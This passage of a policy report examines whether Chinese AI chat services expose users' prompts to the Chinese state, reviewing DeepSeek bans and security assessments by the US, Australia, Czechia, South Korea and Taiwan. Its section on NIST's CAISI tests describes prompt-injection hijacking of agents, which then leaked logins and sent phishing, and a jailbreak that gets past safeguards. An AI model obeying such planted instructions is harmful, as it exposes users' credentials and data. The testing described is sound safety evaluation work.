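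If these accounts are right, Chinese officials can quickly gain access to an AI company when they are worried about its users' data. The published accounts don't indicate whether the officials asked to see the forwarded questions, some of which could have come from foreigners. The investigation was meant to protect Chinese data from the United States, so it is poor evidence that the state collects foreigners' chats for intelligence.

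The evidence against each company as of December 2026 is uneven:

| Company | Technical path | Assertion that the state received user data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Stores users' chats in China | The House committee and an unnamed State Department official |
| Moonshot AI | Stores users' chats in China | None known |
| Alibaba | Unclear for Qwen prompts | A White House memo, on customer data in general |
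| MiniMax | Unidentified people in Beijing and Shanghai opened a link planted in a prompt | None known |
| Z.ai | Unclear, since it generally processes data in Singapore | None known |

Every parent company in the table is subject to Chinese law. There appears to be no publicly documented case of the state accessing user data from any of them. The committee is the only accuser in the table to claim on the record that the state receives data, and it inferred this from the law and the location of the servers. The two accusers that may have based their claims on intelligence have not let anyone examine it.

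### ByteDance and the journalists

The closest precedent involves TikTok. In December 2022, ByteDance admitted that employees had obtained the TikTok data of two journalists, one at the Financial Times and one formerly at BuzzFeed News, and of a few people connected to them. The employees were trying to find out which colleagues were leaking information to the press. They compared the journalists' IP addresses with those of ByteDance staff to see whether any had been in the same place. They did not find the source of the leaks, and ByteDance dismissed four employees, two in China and two in the United States.

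The case shows that people inside a company can look up individual foreigners for the company's own purposes. TikTok had told the public that it stored American users' data in the United States and Singapore, but this did not prevent the misuse. TikTok's initial denial was also unreliable. When Forbes reported in October 2022 that a ByteDance team planned to monitor particular Americans' locations, TikTok publicly disputed the story.

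ByteDance's admission does not show that the Chinese state asked for the journalists' data or received them. Employees obtained the data to find the source of corporate leaks, and companies in other countries have carried out similar leak hunts. But the admission makes one part of the worry about state access more credible, because an official who wanted a foreigner's data would need an employee able to retrieve them, and ByteDance had such employees. It is not known whether DeepSeek or Moonshot restricts its staff's access more tightly. The journalists' IP addresses were also far less revealing than a year of chatbot conversations would be.

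### Why there would be few public cases either way

If Chinese state security had obtained a foreigner's chats, few of the people who knew would have a reason to reveal it. The company and its employees must keep official secrets, and users cannot see who has read their chats. A foreign intelligence service that learned of the access, perhaps by intercepting Chinese communications, would usually keep quiet to avoid exposing its source. The State Department official may have given no details for this reason, or may have had none to give.

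Government access to users' data sometimes becomes public, for example when an employee defects or leaks documents, or when prosecutors use a person's chats in a trial, but this can take years. The American programme PRISM, which obtained users' data from large internet companies, ran for about six years before Edward Snowden's leak revealed it in 2013. DeepSeek has had a large foreign audience only since January 2025.

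The lack of public cases is weak evidence that the Chinese state does not regularly obtain foreigners' chats, and it certainly isn't evidence of a successful cover-up. If regular access would have had a one-in-five chance of producing a public case by now, someone who at first thought regular access and no access equally likely should lower the probability of regular access from 50 percent to about 44. The one-in-five figure is a guess, but the change stays small unless exposure was quite likely.

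### What prompts could be worth to an intelligence service

A single prompt can be valuable to an intelligence service because people explain their problems to a chatbot to get a useful answer. A diplomat who asks for a softer version of a negotiating position reveals both the position and which parts the ministry is prepared to soften. Someone who asks for advice about gambling debts reveals a problem that a recruiter could use to pressure them, and their account details may be enough to identify them.

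Chinese officials evidently think that prompts can expose secrets. According to ynet, some of the user questions that Anthropic said it received concerned military facilities. Three months before that dispute, China's Ministry of State Security warned local developers about unofficial relay services, which give people in China access to foreign models. Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that the warning raised fears of privacy breaches and illicit trade in data. Since the ministry considers Chinese developers' prompts worth protecting, it can presumably see the value of foreigners' prompts too.

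A large collection of prompts could be useful even if none of them contains a secret. An analyst could pick out the accounts that connect from a foreign ministry or an aircraft manufacturer, group their questions by subject, and look for changes over time. If thirty engineers at one chip company start asking about the same manufacturing defect, their questions reveal an unannounced production problem. Sorting millions of conversations once required more analysts than any agency could spare, but a language model can now do much of that work. An agency could also store the conversations and search them years later. A student of no interest in 2026 might be advising a defence minister ten years later, and the old chats could include health worries, political opinions and the names of friends.

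Most prompts would be worthless to a spy. People use chatbots for homework, recipes and routine emails, and officials who handle classified material generally aren't allowed to enter it into any outside service. Hacking a well-protected target's phone or employer would often produce more useful information than waiting for the target to confide in a Chinese chatbot. An intelligence service might therefore ask an AI company for data from a few chosen accounts instead of a copy of everything. Such requests would affect far fewer users and be harder to discover, since a handful of employees could carry them out without building a system that others might notice.

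## How have United States agencies assessed the services?

The US government has barred its civilian agencies from using DeepSeek. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, issued the order on 24 July 2026, and his department (DHS) published it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, on 20 October. Other American agencies have tested Chinese models in the laboratory and accused their makers of copying American ones. That work covers how the models behave and how the companies trained them, but hardly addresses what happens to users' prompts.

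### The law behind the order

Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which created a standing procedure for barring a supplier from many agencies at once. Congress passed the law in response to the case of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company whose products DHS barred from federal agencies in 2017, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*.

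Under that procedure, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a committee drawn from several agencies, investigates suppliers that may endanger national security. People inside or outside the government can refer a supplier to it, and it can use secret as well as public information. The council can only recommend a ban. As Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains, DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. An exclusion order stops agencies from buying a supplier's products, a removal order makes them get rid of those they already have, and Mullin's order does both.

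The law covers risk, including the possibility that someone will use a product to extract data or spy on its users. The council therefore needed to show only that Chinese officials might read an American civil servant's prompts, not that they had. A supplier can object before an order is issued and challenge it afterwards in a federal appeals court. It is unclear whether DeepSeek did either.

The government has rarely used these powers. The first order came in September 2025, when the intelligence agencies excluded Acronis, a Swiss-based cybersecurity company.

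### What agencies must do

The order covers federal civilian agencies, such as the Department of Agriculture, but not their national security systems or systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. It does not ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

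Agencies had to immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and to take those companies' products off approved lists and online marketplaces. They also had to remove DeepSeek products from their systems or request an exception. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the removal requirement also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

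An office in the Department of Agriculture might use Chinese models in three ways. Some employees have the DeepSeek app on their work phones, one team subscribes to Kimi, and the office pays an American supplier for a document-search tool that runs DeepSeek's downloaded weights in Virginia. The order would require the office to remove the app and the search tool, even though the tool sends nothing to China. It would not affect the Kimi subscription, whose chats Moonshot stores in China.

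It is unclear how broadly the phrase about third-party products applies. Developers have trained other models on answers from DeepSeek's R1, and DeepSeek has released small models made this way from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. An agency might not know that a product contains one of them. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, expects third-party uses to be hard to track. Cursor's undisclosed use of a Moonshot model illustrates the difficulty.

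A standard clause in federal contracts bars contractors from supplying or using a banned supplier's products in their work on the contract and requires them to check a government website for new orders, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. The clause would stop an engineering firm from using DeepSeek on a federal bridge survey, but not on a job for a private customer.

Agencies could request exceptions in writing "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". They had to give a compelling reason, such as harm to a critical function, and describe any other way of reducing the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, approves or rejects the requests. Counting from 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. Agencies presumably received the order when Mullin issued it, but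 their suppliers may have learned of it only in October, too late to ask an agency to request an exception for their product.

Press accounts differ on the date of Mullin's letter and on the application deadline. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates the letter to 26 June and reports that agencies must apply 60 days in advance, but the quoted wording contradicts that deadline. The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) dates the letter to 24 July, based on the signed copy printed with the notice, and Bot Mutiny gives the same date.

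Until agencies have removed everything, DHS encourages them to monitor incoming and outgoing network traffic, tighten logging and controls on data leaving their systems, and flag unusual activity. These voluntary steps could reveal an employee who still uses DeepSeek or a program secretly sending files out, but they can't recover prompts that DeepSeek has already received.

### The risks DHS cites

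The order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and NowSecure's analysis of the iPhone app, among other sources. The House report is presumably *DeepSeek Unmasked*, from April 2025. DHS states some of the risks as facts and others only as possibilities:

| Risk | How DHS puts it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China | As fact | DeepSeek's privacy policy |
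| Chinese authorities can get into company systems | As a power that Chinese law gives them | Chinese statutes; the House report |
| DeepSeek collects identifying details when users sign up | As fact | DeepSeek's privacy policy |
| DeepSeek tracks users and fingerprints their devices | "May" | The policy's list of device data; the House report |
| Sensitive prompts go to China | "May" | DeepSeek's privacy policy |
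| The data yield useful intelligence | "Could" | None directly; an inference from the other risks |
| The models contain malware or other flaws | "May" | Unclear |
| The iPhone app has critical flaws | As a finding by outside researchers | NowSecure's tests of the February 2025 version |

The claim about the location of the servers is the best supported, because DeepSeek discloses where they are. DHS is also right that Chinese law gives the security agencies broad access to companies' systems. The order's summary of risks does not cite a case in which the agencies used that power on DeepSeek.

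Online services ordinarily collect names, email addresses and device details. Fingerprinting combines details such as the phone model, screen size and language setting to recognise a device without a login. Johnson notes that several of Mullin's privacy concerns could apply equally to American models. According to DHS, the main difference is that the Chinese state can demand this data from DeepSeek.

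Mullin wrote that prompts "may result in the transfer of sensitive data to the PRC". Every prompt an employee enters in DeepSeek's own app goes to China, so the only doubt is whether it contains sensitive data. "The PRC" could mean the country or its government. Johnson paraphrases the sentence as a transfer to the Chinese government, but DHS's public evidence shows only that the data reach a company in China. Mullin also wrote that the data "could produce actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes, which would require the Chinese government to obtain them.

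The warning about malware has the least public evidence to support it. A file of model weights consists mostly of numbers, but the software distributed with it can contain harmful code, and files in some older formats can run commands when someone opens them. NowSecure's tests don't support this warning because they covered DeepSeek's app, not its models.

NowSecure's findings about the iPhone app were solid, but they were more than seventeen months old when Mullin issued the order, and they did not show that anyone could read chats. DHS could have tested the current app before it called the flaws critical, but the published accounts of the order do not mention a test.

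DHS may have had stronger evidence that it didn't publish. Mullin acted after reviewing the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", some of which may be classified. The published evidence alone is a good reason to keep government text out of a service in Hangzhou.

### Too broad or too narrow?

The Dispute Index observes that the order applies to more than the hosted DeepSeek service it discusses. Most of the risks in the table arise because DeepSeek receives the user's data. They do not apply to the Department of Agriculture's search tool in Virginia, which the office must still remove. For downloaded models, DHS's argument depends mainly on its least supported claim, that they may contain malware or other flaws.

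A broad ban is simpler to apply than repeated checks of each product. An agency buying a finished product can't easily tell whether it runs downloaded weights or sends text to DeepSeek's API, and a supplier could switch from one to the other in an update. But agencies lose some inexpensive models that they could have run safely on their own computers, though they could request exceptions for the most important uses.

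The order also covers fewer services than its reasoning applies to. According to Johnson, DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer it names, but Moonshot also stores chats in China and is subject to the same laws. An employee who loses access to DeepSeek could switch to Moonshot's Kimi, unless the agency has its own rule against it. The order is this narrow partly because, under the 2018 law, the council investigates particular suppliers and products. A rule based on where a service stores prompts and which government can demand them would match DHS's reasons more closely.

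### Beijing's reply

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said on 20 October, in response to a question from the news agency AFP, that China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing tech and trade issues" and would protect the lawful rights and interests of Chinese companies. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports the same remarks, which came from the ministry, not DeepSeek, despite the headline. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

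Mao's published remarks do not address where DeepSeek's servers are or what Chinese law allows. Her complaint is somewhat convincing about the order's treatment of models that run entirely in the United States, but less so about the hosted service, because governments commonly stop officials from sending their work to a rival country. China itself had begun investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over a similar worry about data reaching the United States.

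### What NIST tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested the models directly. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In September 2025, it published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's R1, a later version of R1, and V3.1 with American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so DeepSeek never received the test prompts.

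The evaluation covered capability, security and censorship. The best American model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

One of the security tests measured how easily an attacker could hijack an agent. CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks and placed malicious instructions in the material they had to read. An agent asked to summarise a mailbox might find an email with instructions to send the user's password to a stranger. Agents using the later version of R1, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average twelve times as likely to obey such instructions as agents using American models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave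 away login details.

CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model then complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Part of the gap may arise because CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights without DeepSeek's own service around them, whereas GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are available only through hosted services, which can filter requests before they reach the model. DeepSeek has since released its V4 models, so these percentages may not apply to the models its users get today.

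In the hijacking test, the threat to users' data comes from an outsider who plants instructions in an email or web page. A company could lose its passwords this way even if it ran the model on its own computers and DeepSeek received no data. The test therefore provides no evidence about government access, but it is a better-supported reason for caution with downloaded DeepSeek models than DHS's warning about malware.

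CAISI evaluated another DeepSeek model in May 2026. It has also evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and, with the UK's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3. These evaluations again covered capability, security and censorship. Such tests can't show how long DeepSeek or Moonshot keeps a prompt, which employees can read it, or whether the company gives it to the police. An agency could plant canary links, as Dragos did, but it has no power to demand access to servers in Hangzhou or Beijing. No American agency appears to have published a test of how a Chinese hosted service handles its users' prompts.

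### The advisory on copied models

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

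The advisory concerns American developers' technology and does not accuse the companies of misusing foreign customers' prompts. Its phrase about government awareness suggests that the agencies believe the companies are in close contact with the state, but officials could know that a company was copying Claude without receiving anyone's chats. Two days later, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had forwarded users' questions to Claude, which bears more directly on privacy. Mullin could not have relied on either document because he had issued his order in July.

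### Earlier bans and pending bills

American restrictions began within weeks of DeepSeek's rise in January 2025. The governments of Texas, New York and Virginia acted by executive decision, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Governor of Virginia's executive order, *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025), bans DeepSeek on state networks and on devices that the state owns or leases. The ban applies to state employees, contractors using state equipment, and visitors using a state office's Wi-Fi.

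Federal agencies at first decided individually whether to block DeepSeek. The Department of Commerce was among those that did, as it confirmed in 2025. In December 2025, Congress passed a law aimed at DeepSeek's use in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Mullin's order then covered ordinary civilian systems, which the law had left out.

The government has been more hesitant to restrict private companies' dealings with DeepSeek. As of June 2026, it had held off adding DeepSeek to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, according to Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a blog's repost of a news report. It had also not listed more than a hundred other entities that officials considered security risks. A listing would mainly affect what American companies could sell to DeepSeek, and would not in itself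 stop Americans from using its app.

A Senate bill, S. 765, would write a ban on DeepSeek in executive agencies into law. *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, as published by Congress Docket, would give the White House budget office 60 days to draw up standards for removing it. The bill covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer, DeepSeek's owner, or a company High-Flyer owns. This definition fits the hosted service better than Mullin's order does, and might not cover an American company's product that runs downloaded weights. Like the order, the bill would leave agencies free to use Kimi. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

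## How have other governments' security agencies assessed them?

Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, within weeks of R1's release and well over a year before Mullin's order of July 2026. *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), published by the Czech Republic's National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB), lists measures taken against DeepSeek by 4 April 2025 in Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Australia, Canada, Taiwan, South Korea, India and several American states. Governments offered very different amounts of evidence. Australia cited secret advice, NÚKIB published eight pages of reasons, and the intelligence services of South Korea and Taiwan examined the software.

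### Australia's direction

On 4 February 2025 Stephanie Foster, the most senior civil servant in Australia's Department of Home Affairs, ordered federal bodies to block DeepSeek's apps and web services on government devices and remove any copies they found. The order allows fewer exemptions than Australia's 2023 ban on TikTok, under which an agency's security chief could approve any legitimate business use. For DeepSeek, agencies can seek an exemption only for national security or regulatory work, such as law enforcement, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*.

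Foster's reasons were that DeepSeek collects a lot of data and that this data is exposed to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law". "Extrajudicial" means without a court, which fairly describes the Chinese laws on access to data. She had considered a threat analysis and received advice from the intelligence agencies, but the government published neither. Outsiders can therefore check her premise about Chinese law, but not whether the agencies knew anything more.

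The states then issued their own rules. The South Australian Government (2025) repeated Foster's wording and told agencies to instruct staff not to enter any government information into DeepSeek. Employees may keep the app on their own phones but can't use it for government work. The ruling exempts open models that an agency runs on a government system, if the whole codebase is open to inspection and the agency takes suitable precautions. Mullin's order appears stricter about such models.

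Western Australia's direction, *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025), required the state's agencies to report by 19 February that they had complied. It states that the position on DeepSeek does not extend to other AI products. Agencies follow the state's general AI policy for those products, including Kimi.

Australia's federal government was less strict with companies that run power, communications, finance and transport networks. At a briefing on 5 February, officials gave them "strong encouragement" to keep DeepSeek off their systems but did not use their legal power to require it. The government only urged ordinary Australians to learn how others can use their data online. Justin Bassi, the director of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, questioned how the software could be unsafe for public servants but safe for everyone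 else. *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers* (Packham, 2025) quotes him as allowing that government information might be especially valuable to China, though he doubted that this justified treating infrastructure differently. His criticism is convincing for infrastructure, because an engineer's questions about a fault in the power grid could help a saboteur, but weaker for the general public, whose prompts are mostly of little interest to a spy.

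Alastair MacGibbon of CyberCX, an Australian security company, told Packham that banning one Chinese product after another amounted to "whack-a-mole". Foster's department has since moved some way towards a general system. Cyber Daily reported that in October 2025 she directed agencies to remove products on a central Deny List. It is unclear whether the list includes other Chinese AI services. DeepSeek is the only AI developer named in the titles and summaries of the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, which also has directions on TikTok and Kaspersky.

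### The Czech case against DeepSeek

The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, issued a warning about DeepSeek dated 9 July 2025 and announced it the next day (NÚKIB, 2025). It covers DeepSeek's apps, websites and API, and products from its parent company and affiliates. It applies to the operators of the country's most important computer systems, some of them private companies. The warning doesn't ban these products, but a hospital that runs an essential service, for example, would have to rate the threat from DeepSeek as "High", the third of four levels, in its risk analysis and take measures to match. The Czech government banned DeepSeek's products throughout the state administration. Petr Fiala, then prime minister, said the government had acted on the agency's warning, according to KSAT's *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025).

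NÚKIB's legal argument is mostly familiar. It cites the National Intelligence Law, the Counter-Espionage Law, the rules on reporting software flaws, the general duty to assist the authorities under the National Security Law of 2015, and the Company Law, which provides for Communist Party organisations inside companies. The agency relied on the 2014 version of the Counter-Espionage Law, although China had revised it in 2023 and the newer version would have strengthened its case. Its statement that the industry ministry passes reports of software flaws to the Ministry of State Security is doubtful, because the rules themselves name an emergency-response team and a police-run centre as recipients.

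Its evidence of DeepSeek's closeness to the Chinese state is weaker. The agency noted that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a symposium hosted by Premier Li Qiang, and that through a university professor he was "probably" involved in research with military uses. It also noted that the state had designated DeepSeek's owner, High-Flyer, a national high-tech enterprise. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have that designation, which brings tax benefits. A meeting with the premier shows that the government values Liang's company, but it doesn't show that the company hands over its users' chats.

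China's record of espionage against the Czech Republic is a better argument. Czech intelligence services and NÚKIB attributed a long campaign against an unclassified network of the Czech foreign ministry, which began in 2022, to APT31, a hacking group linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The campaign shows that Chinese intelligence wants Czech government information and will break the law to get it. NÚKIB concluded that China is "highly likely" to use DeepSeek's products for intelligence work. This is a forecast based on motive and opportunity, since the published warning gives no instance of such use. NÚKIB also used classified information, which may contain more. *Warning* (2025), by the security team at the Czech Republic's Masaryk University, describes NÚKIB's step as precautionary and not a response to a specific incident.

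### What the Czech agency found in the app

NÚKIB drew on technical analyses by its own staff and unnamed partners. Much of what it reported about the iPhone app matches NowSecure's February 2025 findings, including the unencrypted device data and the old Triple DES cipher, and its section on the Android app adds further findings.

The most serious claim, made by NÚKIB, is that DeepSeek's Android app did not properly check the certificates that prove a server's identity. Without a proper check, someone running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot could pose as DeepSeek's server and, according to NÚKIB, steal login details and personal messages. If the claim is correct, the Android app was considerably less safe than the iPhone app, where the traffic NowSecure published gave no sign that an eavesdropper could read chats. NÚKIB did not publish its test results or say which version it examined, so users can't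 tell whether an update has fixed the flaw.

Other flaws would help only an attacker who had already installed malicious software on the phone. One, StrandHogg, lets a malicious app show a false login screen in place of the real one. Another, Janus, lets someone alter an app's installation file without invalidating its digital signature. These flaws are reasons for an official to avoid the app, but the Chinese government would have little need for them because it could ask DeepSeek for the data.

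The agency also reported that data from DeepSeek were going to Huawei and China Mobile servers. Feroot had seen no data go to China Mobile, so this is a stronger claim. The agency attributed it to "available information" and said its internal analysis supported its findings on data sharing. It did not specify which data China Mobile received. A partner had also told the agency that the app sent data to servers in Russia run by a Taobao company, part of the Alibaba group. Those servers could simply be rented capacity, and the agency did not describe in its warning what data reached them.

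It recommends that individuals in high political or public positions consider restricting or stopping their use of DeepSeek. It advises everyone else to pay attention to what the app collects and to install only apps they trust.

In September 2025 the agency issued a second warning, which applies regardless of the supplier. NÚKIB (2025) rated the threat as "High" for technologies that transfer data to China, Hong Kong or Macao, or that someone there can administer remotely. Like the first warning, it is not a ban, but critical operators must take account of it. It seems to cover Kimi, because Moonshot stores its users' chats in China. It might also cover a service in Singapore if engineers in Beijing can control the servers. The agency advises the public to consider what information they put into such products.

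### South Korea's check of DeepSeek

South Korea's National Intelligence Service announced on 9 February 2025 that it had carried out a "technical verification" of DeepSeek. Six days earlier it had written to government ministries urging caution with DeepSeek and similar services in official work. The Asia Business Daily's *NIS* lists its main findings:

- DeepSeek collected keyboard input patterns that could identify a person.
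- The app could communicate with Chinese companies' servers, so chat records might reach them.
- DeepSeek used everything that users entered for training, and they could not opt out.
- DeepSeek shared usage information with advertisers without restriction and set no limit on how long it kept data.
- DeepSeek stored Koreans' data in China, where the government could demand them.

Only the second finding clearly required a technical test. Someone could have found most of the others by reading DeepSeek's privacy policy or terms of service, or by checking the settings for an opt-out. The finding about Chinese servers is also tentative. *South Korean spy agency says DeepSeek 'excessively' collects personal data* (The Edge Malaysia, 2025) quotes a statement that describes chat records as "transferable" and gives volceapplog, an address used by ByteDance's analytics service, as an example destination.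 Three days earlier, NowSecure had reported device and usage data going to ByteDance. The Korean service's wording means that chats could have gone there too, but the service did not report seeing any sent.

Two of the findings are now outdated. DeepSeek now lets users opt out of training, and in February 2025 it removed keystroke patterns from its policy, as NÚKIB noted. The policy change doesn't prove that DeepSeek stopped collecting them, and the Korean service does not appear to have published a later test. The complaint about retention still applies.

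The statement on advertisers is harder to assess. Kim (2025), in *South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks*, reports that the data went to advertisers and other companies without an opt-out. If the data included the text of chats, this would be far more serious than sharing usage statistics, which free apps commonly do. The Asia Business Daily refers to information about how people used the service.

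The Korean service also asked DeepSeek where kimchi comes from. The answer was Korea when the question was in Korean and China when it was in Chinese. This caused some irritation in Seoul, but it is unrelated to the safety of users' data.

### Taiwan's tests of five apps

Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, published the broadest set of tests on 16 November 2025. Working with two criminal investigation agencies, it examined DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Tongyi, then the consumer app for Alibaba's Qwen models. It did not test Kimi or the services of MiniMax and Z.ai.

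The bureau used the Taiwanese digital ministry's testing standard for mobile apps. According to the Taipei Times, the bureau checked each of the five apps against 15 indicators in five categories: collecting personal data, asking for excessive permissions, transmitting and sharing data, extracting system information, and accessing biometric data. Tongyi violated 11 indicators, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, and Yiyan nine. DeepSeek, the app that most governments had singled out, violated the fewest, but its eight violations were still more than half of the indicators.

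These scores are a rough guide at best, because they count types of violation without weighing their seriousness. Asking for a user's location might count as much as sending a private conversation to an advertiser. The bureau reported that all five apps requested location data, collected screenshots, harvested device details and made users accept unreasonable privacy terms. Collecting screenshots could be the most worrying of these practices if an app takes them in the background, but it is much less so if users choose to upload them. The published accounts do not make clear which happened. The bureau gave no scores for ChatGPT or any other non-Chinese chatbot, so its results can't show whether the Chinese apps are worse than their competitors.

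A second set of tests assessed the content of the models' answers on ten indicators. The apps called Taiwan a province of China and avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The bureau took this as a sign that the Chinese government censors and controls the models' data systems. Censorship shows that the companies follow government rules on speech, but a model can be censored without the government seeing users' questions. The bureau also warned that the models could "launch remote code execution" in some circumstances. It listed this among its results on content, so it may mean that the models would write code for an attack if asked.

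The bureau based its concern about state access on Chinese law and other countries' warnings. It gave the public the firmest advice of any agency covered here. In its English press release, quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025), it "strongly advises" people to avoid downloading Chinese apps that pose security risks.

Taiwan's government had restricted DeepSeek months earlier, without waiting for such tests. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* cites DeepSeek's Chinese origin and the possible transfer of data abroad as reasons. The restriction covers central and local government, public schools and state-owned companies. Ministries must also ensure that operators of critical infrastructure follow it.

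It is less clear whether officials may use the other four apps. Focus Taiwan reported on 16 November that no public-sector ban covered them. Four days later the deputy digital minister, Isabel Hou, told legislators that all government agencies prohibit the use of Chinese AI applications, according to the Taipei Times. She may have meant the government's general 2019 rules on products that endanger national cybersecurity, which would not need to name each app. Hou added that the government could consider a wider ban on Chinese AI models within its legal powers.

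### Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands

None of these four countries appears to have published a security assessment of a Chinese AI service as detailed as the Czech one. Canada and the Netherlands did restrict DeepSeek. Canada's chief information officer recommended in February 2025 that departments keep it off government devices, because of privacy concerns about how it collects and retains data. The Dutch government discourages civil servants from using apps from countries that run offensive cyber programmes against the Netherlands, and China is one of them. It adopted that policy in 2023, during the debate about TikTok, and applied it to DeepSeek. Because the policy depends on the conduct of an app's home country, Dutch officials can apply it to Kimi without testing the app first.

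British and German security officials have mostly spoken about AI tools in general. SC Media UK's *UK's NCSC warns of security risks from unapproved AI tools* reports a 2026 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about employees using unapproved tools, a risk that applies to American chatbots as well as Chinese ones. *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit* (2026) reports that Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, criticised the leading AI providers in October 2026 for being lax about cybersecurity. Germany's best-known action against DeepSeek came from a privacy regulator rather than a security agency.

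### What the decisions rest on

The table compares the main assessments and adds an Indian one that covers American tools as well.

| Body and date | Products | Who must act | Main reason | Published evidence | Advice to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's finance ministry, January 2025 | ChatGPT, DeepSeek and similar tools | Ministry staff | Confidential documents | None | None |
| Taiwan's digital ministry, early 2025 | DeepSeek | Public bodies, state companies, critical infrastructure | Chinese origin; data leaving Taiwan | None | None |
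| Australia's Home Affairs, February 2025 | DeepSeek's apps and web services | Federal bodies | Orders from a foreign government | None | Learn how others may use your data |
| South Korea's intelligence service, February 2025 | DeepSeek | Ministries, which it urged to take care | Excessive data collection; Chinese law | Summary of findings | None |
| NÚKIB, July 2025 | DeepSeek's apps, websites and API | Operators of important systems | Chinese law, espionage and app flaws | Eight pages of reasons, without test data | Install only trusted apps |
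| NÚKIB, September 2025 | Technology that sends data to China or that people there can control | Operators of important systems | Data or control passing to China | Nine-page warning | Consider what you enter |
| Taiwan's National Security Bureau, November 2025 | DeepSeek and four other apps | Nobody | App tests; Chinese law | Scores for each app | Avoid downloading them |

All the governments except India's cited Chinese law or, more generally, the Chinese state's reach. Only South Korea, Taiwan's National Security Bureau and NÚKIB in its July warning added technical findings of their own. Australia and Taiwan's digital ministry published no tests and acted essentially as a precaution. None of the bodies in the table has publicly described a case of Chinese officials obtaining a user's chats.

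It is reasonable to ban DeepSeek from government devices as a precaution. Employees can use another model, so the ban does little harm, while a leaked negotiating position could do a great deal. The same reasoning is less persuasive for a student who wants a free chatbot and has no secrets. Governments can also instruct their own staff without passing a law, which probably helps explain why the Australian, South Korean and Indian measures cover only official work. The Taiwanese ministry's restriction and both Czech warnings also cover some private companies, but only those that run important systems. None of the measures in the table forbids ordinary people to use DeepSeek at home.

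The governments did not reach their decisions independently, so the number of bans is weaker evidence of risk than NÚKIB suggested. It argued that because such different countries had acted, their concerns must come from an objective evaluation of the risk. But South Australia adopted the federal government's finding, Taiwan's bureau cited foreign bans, and NÚKIB itself relied on partners' analyses and on Wiz's discovery of the open database. Most of them could also read the same privacy policy and Chinese statutes. The measures in place in ten governments may therefore rest on only a few separate technical investigations.

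The assessments also focus mostly on one company, DeepSeek. The September US advisory is the clearest official document of 2026 to name Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai as well, and Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, describes it as being about the copying of American models. No security agency outside the United States appears to have published an assessment of Kimi or of MiniMax's hosted service, even after Dragos published its findings in November 2026.

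### Rules that also cover American chatbots

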